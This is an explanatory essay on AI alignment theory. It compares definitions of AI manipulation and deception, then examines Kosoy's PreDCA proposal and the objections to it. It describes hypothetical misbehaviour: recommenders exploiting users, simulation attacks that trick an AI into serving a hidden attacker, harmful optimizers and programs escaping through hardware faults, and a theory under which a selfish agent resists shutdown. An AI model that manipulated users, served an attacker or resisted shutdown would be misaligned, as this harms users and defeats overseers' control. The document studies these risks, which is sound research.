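Incentives alone can't define manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a definition without intent would be too broad, since it would include something covert and harmful that a system did once while trying actions at random.

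Adding intent to a definition doesn't separate good influence from bad. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that is rewarded when a user watches. It can offer something the user likes or something addictive, and both are equally good at getting the user to watch. The recommender intends the user to watch in either case, so the definition must use covertness or harm to distinguish serving the user from exploiting them.

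We can see what those two elements add by trying three definitions on ordinary kinds of influence.

| Influence | Any intentional influence | Intentional and covert | Intentional, covert and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor openly persuades a smoker to quit | Manipulation | No | No |
| A program orders maths exercises so that students learn faster | Manipulation | Manipulation, if students don't know how it chooses | No |
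| A form makes people organ donors unless they opt out | Manipulation | Manipulation, if they don't notice | Depends on whether bypassing their judgment is a harm |
| Someone describes real plane crashes to stop a friend from flying | Manipulation | Manipulation, if the friend doesn't see why | Depends on the trip |
| A parent uses an obvious guilt trip | Manipulation | No | No |

The first definition is too strict because it also covers persuasion and teaching. Carroll and colleagues report that some researchers have proposed it as a conservative choice, but object that a maths tutor must influence its students' beliefs to be useful. Path-specific objectives have the same drawback. Sahbane and colleagues note that they also prevent an agent from teaching, persuading or coordinating with people.

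If manipulation must be covert, the doctor does not count as manipulative, but the tutor still might, since few students know how a program chooses their exercises. Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say what people must know for influence to count as open. People might need to know that the system exists, how it was trained, or how it makes decisions. Even its designers may not fully know how it makes decisions.

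Requiring manipulation to be covert also excludes too much. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as an example of manipulation that needn't be hidden. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if they don't. Guilt trips don't fit this division well. The target may resent the pressure but can still refuse, whereas coercion, in a definition that Carroll and colleagues quote, leaves the target only one acceptable choice.

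Requiring harm excludes the tutor from the definition, but it also requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. This is the baseline problem from the work on side effects. If we compare people with how they were at the start, informing readers could count as a harm done by a news service. If we compare them with how they would have changed without the system, we have to decide what would take its place. For a recommender, that could be random posts, a competitor's product or no platform at all. People also disagree about which changes are harmful, especially political ones.

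Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want to be influenced (for example, how much time they want to spend on a site next month) and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. This works well for the maths tutor, because a student can ask for help learning. It works less well when the influence also changes what people approve of.

### Faults in the definition and disputes about the word

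Some of these disagreements clearly come from errors in the definition. Hardly anyone who knew all the facts would say that the cases of the seat belts, the spare tyre, the empty cup and the maths tutor involve deception or manipulation. A definition that counts them as either needs correcting, and in most of these cases we can see which clause to change.

In other cases, people know all the facts and still disagree about whether something is deception or manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven versions of the definition of deception. Some philosophers hold that a person can deceive by accident, while others say that such a person only misleads. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Starace and colleagues report that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games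 gave no formal definition of deception. A better formula will not settle whether silence, hidden defaults and foreseen side effects count, because people don't share a judgment that the formula could match.

The firefly case shows that when a definition conflicts with intuition, it can be hard to tell whether to revise the everyday concept or the definition. Fallis and Lewis first rejected the intuition that mimicry is deceptive because it conflicted with their theory, but later found a theory that agreed with it. The fault may have been in their first definition, which is a reason for caution about Kosoy's suggestion that a good theory can correct our judgments.

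Where the concept is unsettled, a designer has to decide what the AI should do. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes one such choice, inferring an AI's intention from either its designers' aims or the foreseeable effects of its behaviour. Under the second approach, the AI that foresees that its summary will mislead the reader would be at fault whether or not it wanted anything from them.

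The designer can also replace the disputed word "deception" with narrower requirements. An AI negotiating for a buyer could keep the buyer's highest price secret from the seller, but would have to tell its overseers everything it knows that bears on their decisions. We would then not need to agree on whether silence is deception before judging whether the AI had kept quiet about failed brakes.

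## How the PreDCA proposal identifies the user, and the objections

A rule about what an AI must tell its overseers assumes that the AI knows who they are. Kosoy's PreDCA proposal tries to define one overseer, the user, mathematically. Connecting a person to the AI with sensors isn't enough to identify them as the user. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of sensors that record a person's muscles and send signals to the AI, which might learn to serve either whoever moves the muscles or whatever controls the sensors. It's also unclear where a person's outputs begin, since muscle movements, nerve signals or even an inner monologue could count as outputs.

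Kosoy proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) in 2022. She later renamed it Physicalist Superimitation and then Computational Superimitation. An agent superimitates another if it pursues the same goals much more effectively. The theory behind the proposal, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is now called Formal Computational Realism.

Under PreDCA, the AI considers many hypotheses about the universe. For each one, it:

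1. finds all the agents;
2. identifies which of them is its user, and discards the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one;
3. infers what the user values from the user's life before the AI began to influence it.

It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, judging outcomes under each hypothesis by the values of the user identified in that hypothesis. There is no reward signal for the AI to seize, and it gains nothing by changing the user's values, because only the user's past counts. These steps specify what the AI should aim for, but not how it would do the calculation. No computer could go through every hypothesis, so Kosoy hopes researchers will find a practical algorithm that approximates the calculation.

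### Which programs the universe runs

To find people, the AI looks for programs, and it treats agents as a kind of program. It can't recognize people by their appearance, because different hypotheses may describe the physical world in completely different terms. The universe runs a program if a different output from the program would have made the world different. Suppose a robot turns left if program $P$ outputs 0 and right if it outputs 1. Changing the output would change the robot's path, so the universe runs $P$.

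*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) states this more exactly. Imagine a list that gives an output for every program we care about. Most such lists contain mistakes, such as $7 \times 9 = 42$. Let $\alpha$ be the set of lists that are consistent with a given history of the physical world. A program runs if all of them agree on its output:

$$P \text{ runs} \iff \gamma(P) = \gamma'(P) \ \text{ for all } \gamma, \gamma' \in \alpha.$$

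If one list in $\alpha$ gave $7 \times 9$ as 16 and another gave it as 42, nothing in the world could depend on the answer, so nobody could have worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or even arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

We can add a second program, $Q$, to the robot example and write each list as a pair of outputs, with $P$'s first. If the robot has turned left and nothing depends on $Q$, then

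$$\alpha = \{(0,0),\,(0,1)\}.$$

Both lists give 0 for $P$, so $P$ runs. They disagree about $Q$, so $Q$ doesn't.

The test works only if the AI starts out uncertain about what programs output. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the original version, called the bridge transform, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. If the AI represents this uncertainty with a single probability distribution, the bridge transform counts almost every program as running. The theory therefore uses sets of distributions, as in the rest of infra-Bayesianism, so that the AI doesn't have to commit to any particular probabilities for a program's output.

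### From agents to a user

The AI next decides which of these programs are agents. Roughly, a program is an agent if it pursues some fairly simple goal much better than a random policy would. The universe may contain many agents, including people, animals, aliens and other AIs.

A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. If $H$ is the agent and $G$ is the AI, then

$$H \text{ is a precursor of } G \iff \text{for some policy } \sigma,\ G \text{ wouldn't run if } H \text{ followed } \sigma.$$

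Precursors include the engineer who switched the AI on, a cat that could have chewed through the power cable, and distant aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago. The precursor test excludes anything the AI creates, which prevents the AI from building a new agent and making that agent its user.

The definition can miss a precursor if a hypothesis simply states that the engineer builds the AI, because the hypothesis may then not describe what would have happened otherwise. Kosoy suggests also testing vaguer versions of the hypothesis that aren't much more complicated, in the hope that one of them leaves the engineer's choice open.

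Kosoy uses cause and effect to pick the user from among the precursors. For example, the AI might start up in a room with the user. The user can read everything on the AI's screen, and a camera shows the AI much of what the user does. This creates a short, tight causal loop that the AI has with nobody else.

To measure how tight the loop is, we suppose that the AI takes a random action $A$ and ask how much another agent could learn about it from its observations $O$. This is the mutual information $I(A;O)$, which Wentworth used for the leaking radio signal. The action has to be random because otherwise $A$ and $O$ might match for some other reason, such as both following the same clock. If the AI prints one of two symbols at random, with equal probability, someone who sees the screen clearly learns one bit, while someone who sees a blurred reflection and reads it correctly three times in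 four learns only about 0.19 bits. The same measure works in the other direction, from the person to the AI.

The loop also takes a different amount of time for different people. The engineer might read a symbol and frown, and the camera might record the frown, all within a second. Somebody on the Moon couldn't complete the loop in less than about 2.6 seconds, because light takes that long to travel there and back. A colleague who reads the logs the next morning takes hours.

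Kosoy first suggested that the user is the precursor with the shortest loop back to the AI. But a camera can't record every nerve signal, so the user's loop may not be very short. She therefore suggested setting a time limit that only the user should meet, and choosing the agent with the most mutual information within that limit. In a later version, every agent within a threshold counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't have exactly one user.

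| Agent | Could it have prevented the AI? | Is its loop short and tight? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone at the screen | Yes | Yes | User |
| Cat asleep in another building | Yes | No | Not a user |
| Distant aliens | Yes | No | Not a user |
| Robot that the AI builds in its first minute | No | Yes | Not a user |
| Colleague sitting beside the engineer | Yes | Yes | Two users, so the AI discards the hypothesis |

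The last row shows a serious weakness, because the AI would discard the true hypothesis and have to act on false ones that happen to contain exactly one user. The same would happen if the engineer left the room too early, since the true hypothesis would then contain no user. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that designers must make sure the room contains no other agents, and it leaves open how to extend the definition to a group of users.

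### Two programs with linked outputs

In a 2022 critique of PreDCA, Martín Soto objected that its test for running programs doesn't really identify which programs run. In his example, two programs examine the same mathematical theory. One looks for a model of the theory, which would show that it is consistent, and the other looks for a contradiction. If one succeeds, the other can't. An AI that understands basic mathematics will therefore conclude that changing either program's output would change the world, even if the universe runs only one of them.

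The same thing happens with the robot if mathematics guarantees that $Q$ outputs the opposite of $P$. The only possible lists are then $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and only $(0,1)$ remains once the robot turns left. Both programs therefore count as running, although the robot contains only $P$. Soto concluded that the test identifies the programs whose outputs the universe has information about.

Kosoy accepts some consequences of this. If one program is an uploaded human and she knows that another always behaves identically, she counts the second as an uploaded human too. Soto responded with a harder case. Suppose $P$ searches for a model of a theory. $Q$ simulates a person in a room with a computer that searches for a contradiction in the same theory and gives the person an electric shock if it finds one. $Q$ then outputs whether the person screamed. If we know that one of the two searches will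 succeed in the time available, $P$'s output tells us $Q$'s. Soto asked whether running $P$ would therefore bring a suffering person into existence.

Kosoy replied that the test would find no person in a computer that runs $P$. If the universe really contained the person, it would also be running many other computations, covering everything the person does along the way. The computer determines only whether there was a scream at the end. Soto accepted this reply.

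The definition still differs from the ordinary meaning of "running" in the case of $Q$, so Soto did find a counterexample. But it probably matters little for identifying the user, because although one bit can easily determine another, an unrelated program is very unlikely to determine everything a person would do in response to everything they might see. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also acknowledges that programs can be entangled, so the facts that the world determines don't always correspond to a neat set of running programs.

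### An AI that believes it is in a simulation

A simulation attack can work even if the attacker doesn't exist. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes an AI called Kappa and a superintelligent agent called Mu, which lives in a hypothetical universe and wants to influence ours. Mu could simulate Kappa's surroundings. Kappa can't tell at first whether it is in the real world or the simulation, so it has to take both possibilities seriously.

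Kappa prefers simple hypotheses, and Mu can make the simulation hypothesis the simpler one. An ordinary AI needs extra rules to get from the laws of physics to its camera's pixels, and Mu can design a simulation in which these rules are simple. If the simulation hypothesis is $k$ bits shorter, Kappa initially considers it $2^k$ times as likely, which is about a thousand times for ten bits. Both hypotheses make the same predictions until a moment Mu chooses, so no earlier observation reduces this advantage. At that moment, the simulation departs from reality in a way that rewards Kappa for doing something irreversible that Mu wants. This requires Kappa to be able to predict Mu's motives in some detail.

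Infra-Bayesian physicalism describes the universe from the outside and doesn't need the extra rules, so Mu can't gain an advantage by simplifying them. But PreDCA gives Mu another way to attack, because an AI that believes the simulation hypothesis will try to do what Mu wants if Mu counts as the user in it. Kosoy raised this possibility when she proposed the causal loop.

In the original proposal, the AI would also use a rough model of human thinking to filter out users that weren't human. Soto objected that an attacker could be as humanlike as the model required. Kosoy later decided that the model was unnecessary, but Soto still thought that a simulator could get the AI to identify it as the user. It could slow the simulation down and react to the AI's outputs sooner, by the AI's clock, than the simulated human could.

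The threshold for qualifying as a user addresses this. If Mu's loop is tight enough to qualify, the human still qualifies, so the hypothesis contains two users and the AI discards it. If Mu doesn't qualify, the human is the only user and the AI serves the human. Mu succeeds only if it qualifies and keeps the human from qualifying.

Soto suggested that Mu could do this by loosening the human's loop. Kosoy replied that observations would then refute the simulation hypothesis, because the simulation has to include the AI and the user responding to each other to match what the AI sees. Soto pointed out that the AI doesn't observe everything, so Mu could, for example, make tiny changes inside the user's brain that slightly delay information. Kosoy answered that a slight delay would leave the user within the threshold. This answer is convincing if the designers set the threshold with some margin.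 But a looser threshold makes it more likely that someone else in the real world will qualify, and then the AI discards the true hypothesis.

### A crude copy of the user

Kosoy was more concerned about a simulation that contains only a rough copy of the user. The copy might be good enough to fool the AI but too crude to count as an agent. The simulator could then be the only user.

She suggested that the theory might need a definition of a "coarse grained agent", so that rough copies could qualify as users. Alternatively, any copy good enough to fool the AI might already be an agent with similar goals, in which case the theory wouldn't need to change. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves the question open. It notes that the copy would have to be so good that the AI couldn't tell it from the real person, and that designers could use an agent detector that accepts rough copies.

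The more the AI sees, the better the copy must be. If the AI receives only a few typed sentences, a fairly simple program might produce them. Months of camera video would be much harder to fake. A more tolerant detector might also accept things in the real room that the stricter one ignores, such as a chatbot on the engineer's phone that imitates the engineer's writing. The true hypothesis would then contain two users. Nobody has worked out whether one detector can accept every dangerous copy and still reject everything else in the room.

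### Harmful optimizers in the search itself

In PreDCA, the AI's actions depend entirely on its hypotheses, so Kosoy expected every attack to take the form of a false hypothesis. Soto doubted this because a realistic AI can't check all possible hypotheses and needs shortcuts to find good ones. Training or searching could produce a harmful optimizer, a process with its own goal, within those shortcuts. The optimizer could favour hypotheses that describe the user slightly wrongly, in ways that lead the AI to act towards the optimizer's goal. Neither of the rules for identifying the user would detect the error, since each hypothesis would contain exactly one user.

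Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that researchers had proved, or at least conjectured with good reason, to reach the correct hypothesis with high probability, rather than rely on shortcuts of this kind. Such proofs exist for simpler methods, including support vector machines, a standard technique for classifying data. She also believes that deep learning has guarantees that nobody knows yet. Researchers would have to discover and adapt them, or invent a different algorithm.

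Kosoy treats hacking separately. A program that the AI runs while it thinks might exploit a fault in the computer and escape. She hopes to give the AI reasonable starting beliefs about this risk, such as that the vast majority of programs are harmless. An AI that was too cautious would hardly run any programs, while one that was too confident might run a dangerous one. Better security would make it easier to find a balance.

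Soto said he hadn't appreciated how much the proposal depends on mathematical guarantees. Another commenter asked whether PreDCA therefore solves the problem by assuming researchers will later have an ideal theory of learning, and to a large extent it does. Kosoy's reply rules out harmful optimizers in the search if the algorithm exists, but neither she nor anyone else knows how to build it for a powerful AI. Until someone does, Soto's objection applies to any attempt to approximate PreDCA with current methods.

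### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy hopes to rule out all false hypotheses of this kind with one theorem. It would resemble a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which roughly shows that two people with the same starting beliefs can't go on disagreeing once each knows what the other thinks, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Kosoy's version concerns two agents who:

1. live in the same physical universe;
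2. affect each other closely enough that each can see what the other sees;
3. have no special position in the universe;
4. start with similar beliefs;
5. perhaps also have similar utility functions.

The conjecture is that their beliefs will become similar, however hard it is to translate one agent's point of view into the other's.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains why this might be true of physicalist agents but not of ordinary ones. Suppose Alice is much more influential than Bob, so simulators have more reason to simulate her. If both are ordinary agents, Alice will find it much more likely than Bob does that she is in a simulation. But Alice watches Bob closely, so anyone who simulates her experience must also simulate Bob. If Bob is a physicalist agent, he counts that simulation as one he might experience. He and Alice should therefore consider it about equally likely.

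If we replace Alice and Bob with the AI and its user, the AI will end up believing only hypotheses that the user would also accept on reflection. These hypotheses contain the user, in the causal loop that identifies the user. Mu could then deceive the AI only with a hypothesis that the user should believe too, and the AI would still be working for the user in that hypothesis.

The fifth condition may make the argument circular. The AI has the same utility function as the user only if it has identified the right user, which is what the theorem is supposed to guarantee. The theorem would then assume its own conclusion, and Kosoy admits that this could make it "a useless tautology". She sees a possible way out through Löb's theorem. FairBot is a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation depends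 on the other's, but Löb's theorem shows that they do cooperate. The analogy is loose, and the same theorem led the five-and-ten agent to take the smaller bill, so we can't assume that this kind of circular dependence will produce the result we want.

The 2023 version of the conjecture doesn't mention utility functions. It concerns two physicalist agents in the same universe who start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. This avoids the circle if it is true, but other conditions remain difficult:

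- Kosoy says it's unclear whether humans are physicalist agents. If they aren't, the theorem won't apply to the user.
- The AI's starting beliefs have to be close to the user's. Kosoy thinks small differences wouldn't matter if the AI could learn from every mistake, but some mistakes are irreversible.
- A useful AI may soon know far more than its user. The condition about shared evidence suits an AI whose advantage comes from thinking faster better than one that has read a million more books.

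The conclusion isn't precise yet either. It refers to what the agents believe after seeing the evidence, but the theory has no general rule for updating beliefs. Kosoy says "similar" would have to refer in some way to how the agents behave.

### Proofs under the newer names

Later work improved the test for which programs the universe is running. In the robot example, the original bridge transform allowed $\alpha$ to be $\{(0,0),(0,1)\}$ or either of the smaller sets $\{(0,0)\}$ and $\{(0,1)\}$. A set with only one list fixes every output, so the original version could never rule out that the universe was running every program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* defines a version that starts from the largest sets consistent with the physical world. This version correctly leaves $Q$ out, and the theory is no longer bound by the monotonicity principle.

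It proves that the new test always produces a consistent hypothesis about which computations run, and that applying the test to such a hypothesis returns the same hypothesis, as we would expect if it already specifies what is running. These results are encouraging, but they don't answer Soto's objection about linked outputs. If $Q$ always outputs the opposite of $P$, the largest set is still $\{(0,1)\}$, and both programs count as running.

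Gergely Szűcs's *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* adds examples and theorems about quantum mechanics and calls the framework "still somewhat tentative". Neither work proves that the AI would identify the right user, and nobody seems to have published a proof of the agreement conjecture under the old or the new names.

In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy describes PreDCA as "one candidate approach" to alignment. Kosoy's group is also working mainly on other subjects: how learning algorithms exploit structure in the world, how agents reason about their own thinking, and how several agents interact. Progress on the first could help supply the learning algorithm that Kosoy's reply to Soto depends on.

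*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes PreDCA as an informal model that researchers would first turn into a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions and then make more realistic. Even a very small toy model would help with the objections, because a researcher could use it to calculate what the AI does when a second person enters the room and how crude a copy of the user can be before the agent detector misses it.

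## How the PreDCA proposal infers the user's values, and the objections

Once the AI in PreDCA has identified its user, it infers what the user wants by looking for a utility function that the user's policy does well at maximising. Any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, so the definition also needs a way to reject contrived ones.

### Scoring a goal in bits

Kosoy's 2022 rule favours goals that are simple and that the user pursues much better than chance. Let $K(U)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the utility function $U$, and let $\pi$ be a policy chosen at random. Then

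$$P(U) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi}\big[\,U(\pi) \ge U(\pi_{\text{user}})\,\big]}.$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a score, on which one extra point makes a goal twice as likely:

$$\text{score}(U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi}\big[\,U(\pi) \ge U(\pi_{\text{user}})\,\big] - K(U).$$

Suppose the user has a genuine goal that takes 40 bits to describe, and only one in $2^{100}$ random policies achieves it as well as the user's own policy does. This goal scores $100 - 40 = 60$.

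A commenter pointed out that a contrived goal can score higher than the user's genuine one. An example is "behave exactly as this brain does", which gives utility 1 to the user's actual behaviour and 0 to anything else. If the behaviour consists of 1,000 yes-or-no choices, a random policy matches it with probability $2^{-1000}$. A brain has regular habits, so a 500-bit program might be enough to describe all those choices. The contrived goal then scores $1000 - 500 = 500$, which makes it $2^{440}$ times as likely as the genuine one. An AI that adopted it couldn't help the user, because nothing would count as an improvement on what the user already does.

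The objection assumes that a random policy makes each choice by tossing a coin. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* had already suggested using a distribution that favours policies with short programs. Under that distribution, the user's policy has a probability of at least about $2^{-500}$. The contrived goal therefore gains at most about 500 points for being hard to match, and loses about 500 for its description.

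### The 2023 measure

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* builds this correction into a new measure of agency. If we treat the user's beliefs as known, it is

$$g(\pi_{\text{user}}) = \sup_{U}\Big(\min_{\pi' :\, EU(\pi') \,\ge\, EU(\pi_{\text{user}})} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U)\Big).$$

For each goal, we find the shortest program whose policy does at least as well as the user's, and subtract the length of the goal's description from the program's length. The goals with the highest or nearly the highest scores are the candidates for what the user wants. The goal of behaving exactly as the user's brain does now scores about $500 - 500 = 0$, because only the user's own policy achieves it. If no program shorter than 100 bits does as well as the user at the genuine goal, that goal still scores 60.

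A policy can't score much higher than the length of its shortest program, so Kosoy interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's older measure of intelligence wouldn't work here because it judges every policy by a utility function chosen beforehand.

The new measure works poorly in small worlds. If a world is simple enough for a program to try every policy, one short program can find the best policy for any goal it is given. That program plus the goal is barely longer than the goal alone, so no goal can score much above zero, however well the user pursues it. Kosoy's definition avoids this by using a prior over all computable environments, for which no program can find the best policy. She expects to eventually replace this definition with one that accounts for limits on computation. Researchers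 would need something like that version before they could test value inference in a toy environment.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour can't reveal a person's goals, even if we prefer simple explanations. An explanation of someone's behaviour combines a goal with an account of how the person acts on it, and very different combinations predict the same actions. Someone who eats badly may want to be healthy but lack willpower, or may want the life they have.

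Favouring simpler explanations gives the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour no real advantage. A goal and a full account of the person's mistakes together determine the behaviour, so they can't be shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Saying that the person wants to do exactly what they did, and never errs, is barely longer than that description. Reversing both the goal and the way the person pursues it adds only a few bits.

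Kosoy thinks that inferring goals is possible, and her measure departs from the argument at one point. It doesn't look for the shortest complete explanation of the behaviour, so it doesn't need to describe the mistakes. It gives a goal credit only for how hard it is to do as well as the user. Here are the scores, in rough figures, for a user whose policy takes 500 bits to describe:

| Explanation of the same behaviour | Description of the goal | Shortest policy that does as well | Score |
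|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be healthy, but makes mistakes | 40 bits | 100 bits | 60 |
| Wants to behave exactly like this, and never errs | 500 bits | 500 bits | 0 |
| Wants to be ill, and chooses badly | 40 bits | Almost none | −40 |
| Wants nothing, and acts from habit | Almost none | Almost none | 0 |

The third goal does badly because the user is so poor at being ill that a trivial policy does as well.

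To infer a user's values, PreDCA has to assume that people pursue their real goals with some skill. This is generally reasonable, but it can fail when people most need help. Suppose a smoker wants to quit but is very resourceful at finding cigarettes late at night. "Wants to smoke" could then score higher than "wants to quit", and the AI would supply the cigarettes.

PreDCA has a partial answer, because a policy includes what the smoker would do in every situation, not just what anyone has seen them do. If the smoker would take a pill that ended the craving, that is evidence that they want to quit. Kosoy also suspects that a later version of the measure could treat some of a person's inner life as part of their policy, so that it depends less on outward behaviour. But nobody has calculated whether the score would be right for an addict.

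Different combinations of values and beliefs can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance of rain and would pay \$20 to avoid getting wet, while Bob thinks the chance is 40% and would pay \$5. Carrying an umbrella is worth \$2 to each of them, so they make the same decision. Kosoy suggests inferring the product of belief and value instead of each separately. That may be enough, because she counts an AI as aligned if it maximizes the user's utility function as judged by the user's beliefs. The AI could still outperform the user by gathering more evidence and doing more computation.

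Another difficulty is that the AI can probably infer a goal precisely only from an agent that pursues it almost perfectly, and such an agent doesn't need help. With a less capable user, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of the AI's greater ability. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges this and proposes giving the AI faster hardware than the user has, so that its advantage outweighs the errors.

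### A refuted conjecture about ideal agents

Kosoy conjectured that the inference would at least work for an ideal agent. If a policy is optimal for two computable utility functions $U_1$ and $U_2$, they should be "locally equivalent". This means that for any infinite history, there is some finite beginning such that, on all histories that share it,

$$U_1 = \alpha U_2 + \beta \quad\text{with } \alpha > 0.$$

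Such a rescaling makes no difference to any choice between those histories, so the policy would nearly determine the agent's goal.

The conjecture is false as stated. The utility functions it covers can depend on the agent's actions, so two of them can assign different values to outcomes that follow a terrible first move. An ideal agent never makes that move, so its policy can be optimal for both.

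Discussion of the conjecture produced four possible repairs:

- Let utility depend only on what the agent observes, not on its actions.
- Use only "instrumental" rewards, which depend on how the environment would respond to the agent from then on.
- Require the two functions to agree only about histories that can occur under the agent's policy. This might not be enough for an AI that has to do better than the user.
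- Require the policy to be optimal even after mistakes it never makes. It's unclear how to extend this to agents that aren't ideal, which includes every human user.

A reader then found a counterexample to the first repair. We can picture it as an agent with two buttons and a light that shows green or red at each step. Let $k$ be the number of greens before the first red, and let

$$U_1 = 1 - 2^{-k}, \qquad U_2 = 1 - 3^{-k},$$

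with both equal to 1 if the light stays green forever. Under reasonable assumptions about the prior, always pressing the first button is optimal for both functions. But each extra green closes half of the remaining gap to 1 under $U_1$ and two-thirds of it under $U_2$. This remains true however many greens have already appeared, so no rescaling turns one function into the other.

The difference would matter to an AI with options the user never had. Suppose it can either guarantee exactly one green or gamble on a 60% chance of green forever and a 40% chance of none. Under $U_1$, the guarantee is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.6, so the AI should gamble. Under $U_2$, the guarantee is worth 0.67 and the gamble is still worth 0.6, so it shouldn't. The AI can't tell which utility function is right by observing a user who always presses the first button.

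The third repair also fails on this example, because the two functions disagree even about histories in which the agent always follows its policy. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges in an addition that the original conjecture is false and leaves open whether another version is true. Without such a theorem, the measure can still be used to reject absurd goals, but there is no guarantee that the remaining goals agree about the choices the AI will face.

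### Why the original theory couldn't represent an aversion to suffering

Inferring the user's values perfectly would not have helped if the AI couldn't represent them. The 2021 version of infra-Bayesian physicalism could only represent values that satisfy the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse. A user who would prefer no world to a world of torture has values that violate this principle.

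Suppose a program simulates a person in pain and outputs 0 or 1. Let $\alpha$ be the set of outputs consistent with the physical world. By the test for running programs, the program is running if $\alpha$ is $\{0\}$ or $\{1\}$, and it isn't running if $\alpha$ is $\{0,1\}$. Let the loss be 10 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't.

In an empty universe, the natural answer is $\{0,1\}$. But the original bridge transform also allows $\{0\}$ and $\{1\}$. The agent judges each option by its worst case, so it assigns a loss of 10 to the empty universe. Starting the simulation also gives a loss of 10, so the agent has no reason not to start it. In effect, the theory replaces any loss function $L$ with

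$$L_{\max}(\alpha) = \max_{\varnothing \ne \alpha' \subseteq \alpha} L(\alpha').$$

Kosoy and Appel allowed the smaller sets so that adding detail to a description of the world could only narrow the possibilities. A description of a room's furniture may show no sign of a program that a description of its atoms would reveal, so it has to leave open that the program is running. The same applies to every program and every description, since there might always be more detail to find. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore acts as though every program it considers bad is already running.

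*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists strange consequences of its framework. Destroying everything is always the worst possible outcome, and creating a separate world can never be bad on balance. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself do no harm because only the best-off copy counts. The article notes that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to accept shutdown.

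### Torture for an ice cream

David Matolcsi argued that the fault is in infra-Bayesianism itself. He assumes that the badness of torturing identical copies of a person in exactly the same way grows less than proportionally with the number of copies, for example as its square root. He then considers an infra-Bayesian agent that is offered a deal in which it creates a person and tortures them for a hundred years, and a child gets an ice cream.

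The agent assumes the worst about whatever it can't observe, such as the inside of quarks, so it supposes that vast numbers of copies of this person are already suffering there. If there are $10^{18}$ of them, one more adds only about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ to the badness, whereas the first copy would have added 1. The agent doesn't suppose there are hidden ice creams, because those would be good. The child's ice cream therefore counts in full, and the agent accepts the deal.

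Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows for any given computation to be running somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism made that assumption because it affects how hypotheses behave when someone adds detail to them. She conjectured that this behaviour was important for learning, but didn't know whether it was necessary.

Matolcsi also objected to a defence that Kosoy had sometimes considered, that an AI bound by the principle wouldn't create much suffering because it would rather use the resources to create happiness. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* similarly suggests that PreDCA would have no strong incentive to run programs its user dislikes. This isn't reassuring, because the agent in the ice cream case doesn't aim to cause the torture but will accept any amount of it as a by-product of something slightly good.

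### Why Kosoy kept the theory

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel offered four possible explanations, roughly in order of plausibility:

1. People aren't fully physicalist agents, so the principle needn't apply to them.
2. Something is wrong with the mathematics.
3. An agent can never be sure that death is the end. Someone who seems to prefer death to a terrible life may just expect something better than the worst to follow.
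4. The principle is correct, and people should accept its consequences.

They kept working on the flawed theory because they expected this either to lead to a better version or to clarify what one had to achieve. In a review a year later, Kosoy called the principle the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of still required accepting something strange, but she had found no new problems, and the theory remained her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

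While the principle remained in place, it also complicated PreDCA. One option was to treat the user as an ordinary agent and translate the user's values into the AI's physicalist terms, but this would have lost the user's aversions. Another was to build a new kind of AI that gives the user a special place in its picture of the world, instead of itself. Kosoy had only an early sketch of this second option.

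### The conservative bridge transform

The 2025 repair, the conservative bridge transform, starts from only the largest sets. Roughly, it treats a program as not running unless something in the description requires it to run. In an empty universe, the only set is now $\{0,1\}$, so the simulation isn't running and the loss is 0.

The table gives the worst-case loss for each choice. The last two columns replace the person in pain with a happy person, whose existence counts as a loss of −10.

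| Version of the theory | Pain: don't run | Pain: run | Joy: don't run | Joy: run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 2025 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The old agent creates the happy person but is indifferent to creating the suffering one. The new agent creates the happy person and avoids creating the suffering one, as most users would want.

The change gives up the property that caused the problem, since extra information can now add possibilities. Take the same program, and suppose the physical world has only one possible state. If the agent knows nothing about the program's output, the new transform gives $\{0,1\}$, so the agent is confident that the program isn't running. If the agent's hypothesis instead specifies that the output is 0, the transform gives $\{0\}$, and the program counts as running even though nothing physical has changed.

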